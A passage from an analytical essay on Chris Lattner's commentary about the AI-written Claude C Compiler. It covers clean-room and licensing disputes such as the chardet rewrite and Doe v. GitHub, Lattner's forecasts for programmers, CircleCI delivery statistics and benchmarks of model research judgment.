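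In a traditional clean-room project, one team studies the original program and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from that description. If the two programs are similar, the second team can show that it didn't copy. Carlini bases his clean-room claim on Claude's lack of internet access. His use of GCC to find faulty files fits the traditional meaning, since running a program doesn't require anyone to read its code. But if Lattner is right about the training data, the project doesn't fit that meaning, because Claude did the second team's job after being trained on the original code.

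The tidy source code made Jones suspect that it consisted of pieces from existing compilers, so he searched for a selection of its comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers. He found no matches. This counts against wholesale copying of text, but a translator can easily reword or omit comments. The search also couldn't reveal much about the lexer, parser and code generators, which have few comments.

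A programmer called fuhsnn, who maintains a C compiler derived from a small one named chibicc, made a more specific accusation on Hacker News. According to fuhsnn, the agents' working directory contained the source code of several other C compilers, including chibicc, and of GNU binutils, which includes an assembler and a linker. These projects were there so that the agents could test whether CCC compiled them. But fuhsnn said that nobody can prove Claude took nothing important from them, and that CCC behaved like chibicc in about 30 edge cases.

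chibicc would be a convenient model to follow. Its author, Rui Ueyama, describes *chibicc* as probably still a toy compiler, but it implements most of the 2011 version of C and can compile SQLite, Git and itself. Shared quirks are also a better test for copying than comments, because they can survive a change of language. Two correct compilers will agree wherever the C standard dictates the answer, so only cases in which both are wrong, or in which the standard leaves a choice, can point to a common origin. Even then, small compilers tend to omit the same difficult checks. The weight of the 30 matches therefore depends on what kind of cases they are and on how often the two compilers differ, and fuhsnn's comment gives neither. The matches couldn't show where the influence came from, either. Ueyama published the current version of chibicc in 2020, so Claude could have learned its habits in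 training without opening the copy in the directory.

Another reader suggested that Anthropic release logs showing how Claude used those files. Carlini's script saved the output of each session to a log file, but the output may not list every file an agent read. Such logs could show whether the agents consulted chibicc while they worked, but not what the model retained from its training.

The evidence so far suggests strong influence but does not establish that Claude copied protected code. The clean-room label is still misleading. A clean-room process is meant to rule out access to the original, and a lack of internet access does not do that for a model that was probably trained on the original.

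### Rewriting licensed code

Two weeks after Lattner's essay, a dispute broke out over chardet, a much smaller program that guesses which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote this Python library and released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence. In 2026 its long-standing maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used Claude to rewrite it completely and released the result under the permissive MIT licence. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that Pilgrim called this an explicit violation of the LGPL because the maintainers had ample exposure to the original code, so the rewrite was not done in a clean room.

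Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a means to an end, and that he could show in other ways that the new version was independent. He had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on code under the LGPL or the stricter GPL, and run a comparison tool that found almost no similarity to earlier versions. Willison noticed that Claude had nevertheless looked at the old source at one point. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard later published transcript evidence for each time this happened, and conceded that Claude had been exposed to chardet before the rewrite.

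Corbet explains why code that bears little similarity to an original may still derive from it. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a comparison tool would find little in common, yet most people would agree that the new code derived from the old. But an AI rewrite doesn't have to follow the original's structure. Armin Ronacher (2026), a programmer who had long wanted chardet to have a different licence and admits his bias, had an AI port one of his own libraries to another language by working through its test suite. The port did much the same things as the original but had a different design. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, saw no basis for requiring the new chardet to use the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quoted in late March, he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable expression surviving from the earlier versions.

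Fontana's test is also the right one for CCC. Critics would have to identify specific protected passages in GCC or another compiler and show that CCC's Rust code reproduces them. The headers Lattner mentions are the most promising place to look, but a header is often mostly names and values that any compatible compiler needs, which would weaken a claim based on them.

A US appeals court ruled on a related question in September. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that the coding tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing information such as an author's name from a copyrighted work. The court upheld the dismissal of this claim. According to the court staff's summary, the judges reasoned that the tools create new works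 that never contained the information, rather than removing it from copies of existing works.

Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*, calls this the first major appellate ruling on how AI coding tools can use open-source code. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The ruling helps companies that sell coding tools, but it doesn't decide the questions about chardet or CCC, because the claim concerned missing attribution. A translation can be a new work in the judges' sense and still infringe the copyright in the original. The judges also didn't consider the programmers' separate "input" theory, because the programmers had forfeited it.

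Lattner's own forecast is more about business than law. Near the start of his essay he asks, "Is proprietary software cooked?" He answers that companies face an era of automated reimplementation, but that proprietary software won't suddenly become obsolete. When anyone can cheaply reproduce an established design, owning a codebase gives less protection, and companies will have to compete through execution, continuous innovation and the communities around their products. He expects the law and institutions to adapt, as they did when Linux and open-source software spread, and he is betting that ecosystems built on human collaboration will replace older ones that can't keep up. His company, Modular, was trying to build such an ecosystem, so he was also predicting that its strategy would succeed.

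CCC gives the forecast some support, because Carlini's method of checking against GCC needs only a working copy of the reference program. Anyone with a copy of a proprietary program could do the same, unless its licence forbids it. The Hacker News user luckystarr reported using the method to write a compiler for MIB files, which describe the data that network equipment can report. The user checked it against an existing tool, smidump, and says the new compiler is now more correct, because smidump still crashes on some inputs. The method suits programs whose output is easy to compare, but is less useful for a product whose value lies in its customers' data or in the other software that works with it.

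Copyright may also protect proprietary code less well than open-source code against this kind of rewriting. Pilgrim could argue that Claude had probably been trained on chardet, but a model has usually not been trained on secret source code, so the code's owner would find it harder to argue that the model copied it.

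## What the essay says about programmers' work, and how readers received it

Although Lattner thinks companies that rely on owning a codebase will suffer as software becomes easier to implement, he expects programmers to benefit. He points out that early programmers wrote assembly code by hand, and that once they could trust compilers to do this, they attempted much more ambitious programs and entire industries emerged. He thinks AI will likewise probably lead to more software rather than fewer programmers, and he expects more experiments, more specialised tools and software for problems that previously weren't worth automating.

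In Lattner's account, AI takes over rewrites, migrations between systems, and routine code. Engineers spend their time specifying what a system should do, checking that it does, and shaping its design. The scarce skills become choosing the right abstractions, defining worthwhile problems, and managing complexity. He also expects some poorly managed code to grow into "incomprehensible nightmares", and he doesn't know who will maintain all the new software.

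This forecast depends on how much more software people want. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce twice as much. Companies would need 50% more programmers if customers wanted three times as much software, but a quarter fewer if customers wanted only 50% more. One reader on Hacker News similarly wrote that the outcome depends on whether there are enough new business problems to solve. Demand grew fast enough after compilers arrived, but it may not do so again.

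Compilers left programmers to decide what to build, design it and find their own mistakes. AI agents already do some of this work. The agents that wrote the Claude C Compiler picked their own tasks, wrote design documents and fixed bugs. So Lattner's forecast depends partly on people staying better than AI at the skills he calls scarce, or at least remaining worth employing for those skills.

The essay gives no employment figures, and Lattner has since offered only anecdotes. In an interview in April, he said that most people were talking about layoffs or about not hiring junior programmers, while Modular was hiring new graduates and interns because it had more interesting problems than people to solve them. Modular had almost 200 staff at the time, too few for its hiring to show much about the profession. Testing the forecast would require data on programmers' jobs, preferably separated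 by experience, because the total could stay stable while openings for beginners fell.

### What he asked of Modular's staff

Lattner bases three expectations for his company on the forecast. First, every employee, including administrative and sales staff, must actively adopt AI tools and remain responsible for the results. Engineers have to understand and check AI-produced code as thoroughly as code they wrote by hand. Nobody did this while the agents wrote CCC. The rule limits how much time AI can save, since an engineer may need a long time to understand code that an agent wrote in minutes.

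The second expectation is that engineers leave mechanical work to AI and move their effort to design. They should state clearly what they want, write tests that check the outcome, and improve the system's structure. Lattner says this gives all engineers management responsibilities.

Lattner also wants Modular to invest in documentation, clear interfaces and a community of outside developers. He argues that AI makes well-documented systems much easier to extend and makes badly structured ones deteriorate faster. He thinks that as code becomes easier to produce, getting people to work towards the same goals becomes the harder problem.

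Modular had not fully met this last expectation by April. Lattner said its internal design documents went out of date and described a fix that the company hadn't had time to build. AI would draft a description of each part of the code, engineers would correct it, and a weekly automated job would look for descriptions that no longer matched the code.

### From warning to requirement, with the same small gain

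Lattner was more wary of AI coding four months before the essay. *Build to Last* (Howard, 2025), an article on the website of the AI education group fast.ai, reports a conversation with him recorded on 5 October. Lattner estimated that AI improved his own work by 10 to 20%, through what he called "really fancy code completion". He worried that it threatened software craftsmanship by encouraging people to make symptoms go away without thinking about design.

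Lattner gave the example of a senior engineer who had let an agent work on a reported bug. The agent proposed a change that made the symptom disappear, but the change was so wrong that merging it would have replaced one bug with many others that were harder to understand. Lattner was less worried about this engineer, who knew not to accept the change, than about a culture in which people spend tokens and hope for the best. He advised new graduates to aim for mastery instead of relying on AI to make them ten times as productive.

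He also doubted forecasts that AI would soon replace programmers. In 2017, when he led the software team for Tesla's Autopilot, he was convinced that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. He saw the same confidence in predictions about programming.

In October, Lattner had mostly warned against using AI carelessly. By February he was also warning programmers against falling behind, and he compared those who ignored AI to programmers who refused to use source control (tools like git) twenty years earlier. He still insisted that engineers understand what they ship.

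In the April interview, the Refactoring Podcast's *Every Engineer Is a Manager Now*, Lattner says the tools have become much better since November, but his own productivity has barely changed. He puts his gain at 10 to 15%. He says the tools are more reliable and make programming more pleasant, especially when he has to rename things or update tests, but he still hasn't seen them take a general direction and carry it out.

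Lattner explains that most of the work of making software is deciding what to build and dealing with other people, not writing code. If a programmer spends a fifth of the week writing code, a tool that doubles their coding speed saves a tenth of the week, enough time for about 11% more work. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would allow only 25% more. A large improvement in coding tools can therefore make little difference to someone like him. His figure is a personal estimate, and he says that less experienced programmers gain much more.

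In the interview, Lattner still expects more software, but says the world needs better software and good new ideas, not more copies of existing programs. He also worries about open-source projects, where contributors can now produce code with little effort while maintainers still have to review it all. If maintainers have no time for newcomers, fewer newcomers will become maintainers, which would be a serious problem for a profession that he says increasingly depends on experienced judgment.

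### What the CircleCI figures count

To support his warning about falling behind, Lattner cites statistics from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams. He writes that the gap between teams that successfully adopt AI and those that don't is measurable and widening fast. The top 5% of teams nearly doubled their output in a year, while the bottom half stagnated. The most productive team of 2025 had about ten times the throughput of the top team of 2024.

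CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) does contain these figures. The top 5% of teams went from 6.8 to 13.4 "workflow runs" a day, up 97%, while the median team's figure rose 4%. The leading team ran about 136,000 a day. In a summary published the same day as Lattner's essay, CircleCI (2026) warns that the 59% rise in the average is misleading on its own, because most of it came from the top teams.

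A workflow run is an automated check of the code, typically started when somebody submits a change. If an agent submits a faulty fix and needs nine more attempts, CircleCI can count ten runs for one finished change. Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that workflow runs are neither releases to customers nor finished features. Counting them has a similar weakness to counting the lines of code written by AI, which Lattner had called "a completely useless metric" in October.

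CircleCI's separate figures for different branches are more informative. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge their changes into the main branch, from which the team releases its product. The annual changes in daily runs were:

| Teams | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10% | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5% | +85% | +26% |

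The top 5%'s gain on the main branch is much smaller than the near-doubling Lattner cites. Only 70.8% of runs on the main branch succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. This fits his view that checking and integrating code become harder as writing it becomes easier.

The figures don't show that AI caused the gap. CircleCI analysed 28 million runs from September 2025, but its methodology lists no measure of how much AI each team used. A team could have moved up by hiring people or splitting its tests into more workflows. CircleCI also sells a product meant to relieve the bottleneck it describes.

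A later edition, CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), puts the top 5% of teams at nine times the median team's activity on the main branch, up from eight times. However, the earlier ratio is based on 13.4 and 1.7 runs a day, which the first report gave as totals for all branches, so the two ratios may not be comparable. The median team's activity was flat over the year on the main branch and grew by 7.7% on feature branches. The data support Lattner's claim that the most active teams are getting further ahead of the rest, but not his claim that their use of AI explains it.

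### How well models exercise judgment

The other part of Lattner's forecast, that people will keep the work requiring judgment, is easier to test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models and experts chose experiments and interpreted the results, while one coding agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. This limited the effect of programming skill on the comparison.

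Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the comparison used the best expert attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

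Deciding which experiment to run next takes judgment, so this result counts against any claim that judgment in general remains human. But the problems came with a clear score. A close equivalent in software would be making a slow program faster, where an engineer can try a change and measure the effect. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving, a skill Lattner considers scarce.

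They hid the scoring method on four of the problems, using two older models, and both models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores. The models also had trouble judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and then ignored smaller improvements, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

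Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing the choice of problems. They asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Most of the models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time.

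Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to focus on this. An engineer might make a similar mistake by choosing the design that best fits a customer's request when the request is misguided.

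The human ratings used as the standard were also unreliable. Ten researchers rated the proposals, at first with about six minutes for each. Their initial preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 77% only after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had limited the comparison to confident judgments with large differences in score. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would also have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

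TASTE therefore weakly supports Lattner, and TasteVal shows that models can already beat experts at some decisions within a well-defined problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. That result supports Lattner's advice to keep checking AI's work. None of these tests measured whether a software design stays easy to change over many years, which is central to his idea of good architecture.

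Lattner ends the essay by writing that "meaning, direction, and responsibility remain fundamentally human". He could turn out to be wrong about direction as models improve, but responsibility depends partly on rules. A company can require a person to answer for its code no matter how good the model that wrote it is.

### How readers received the essay

The essay drew some respectful attention but little debate about its forecast. Willison highlighted its points about judgment, design and automated rewriting, and described Lattner as generally impressed by a compiler that was still a long way from production use. He didn't challenge any of the claims. Regehr also recommended the essay.

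Hacker News users submitted the essay six times within a couple of days. One thread, *Chris Lattner* (de_aztec, 2026), received eight comments, none of them about programmers' jobs. In four, users argued over whether language models are intelligent. Two concerned the repeated submissions, and one was about AI's use of power, water and land. In the remaining comment, layla5alive complained that most of the text sounded as if AI had written it and that it was redundant.

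The essay repeats several times, in slightly different words, that deciding what to build becomes harder as building gets easier. People also repeat themselves, so this isn't good evidence that AI wrote it. Lattner would be responsible for the text either way under his first rule for his staff.

On Tildes, the person who posted the essay pointed out that Lattner ran a company selling generative AI products. Another reader welcomed the warning, saying that such articles usually come from people at AI companies who exaggerate the benefits. This reader found Lattner more honest than most, but thought he should have said more about how far CCC was from being useful software.

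Lattner has a specific commercial interest in AI that translates code. Modular's language Mojo competes with CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its AI chips. In the Refactoring Podcast interview, Lattner calls translating CUDA code into Mojo a perfect use for AI tools, because it gets programmers off a proprietary system quickly. If AI makes rewrites and migrations easy, as he predicts, Modular could win customers more easily, so he has a reason to emphasise the prediction, though it may still be right. His statement that much better tools had not made him more productive is more credible because it is less convenient for someone selling AI.

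A later commenter on Hacker News cited the essay as proof that humans will stay necessary, arguing that Lattner had found nothing innovative in CCC and that AI therefore cannot advance the state of the art by itself. The essay's closing lines give this argument some support. But Lattner was describing current systems, not a permanent limit, and later models have already produced new ideas, as in the spanning-tree paper.

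One reader asked what percentage of developers advance the state of the art. The proportion is surely small, so even if humans remain better than AI at invention, that would directly protect few jobs. For most programmers, Lattner's forecast depends on his economic argument that people will want enough new software to keep programmers employed designing and checking it.
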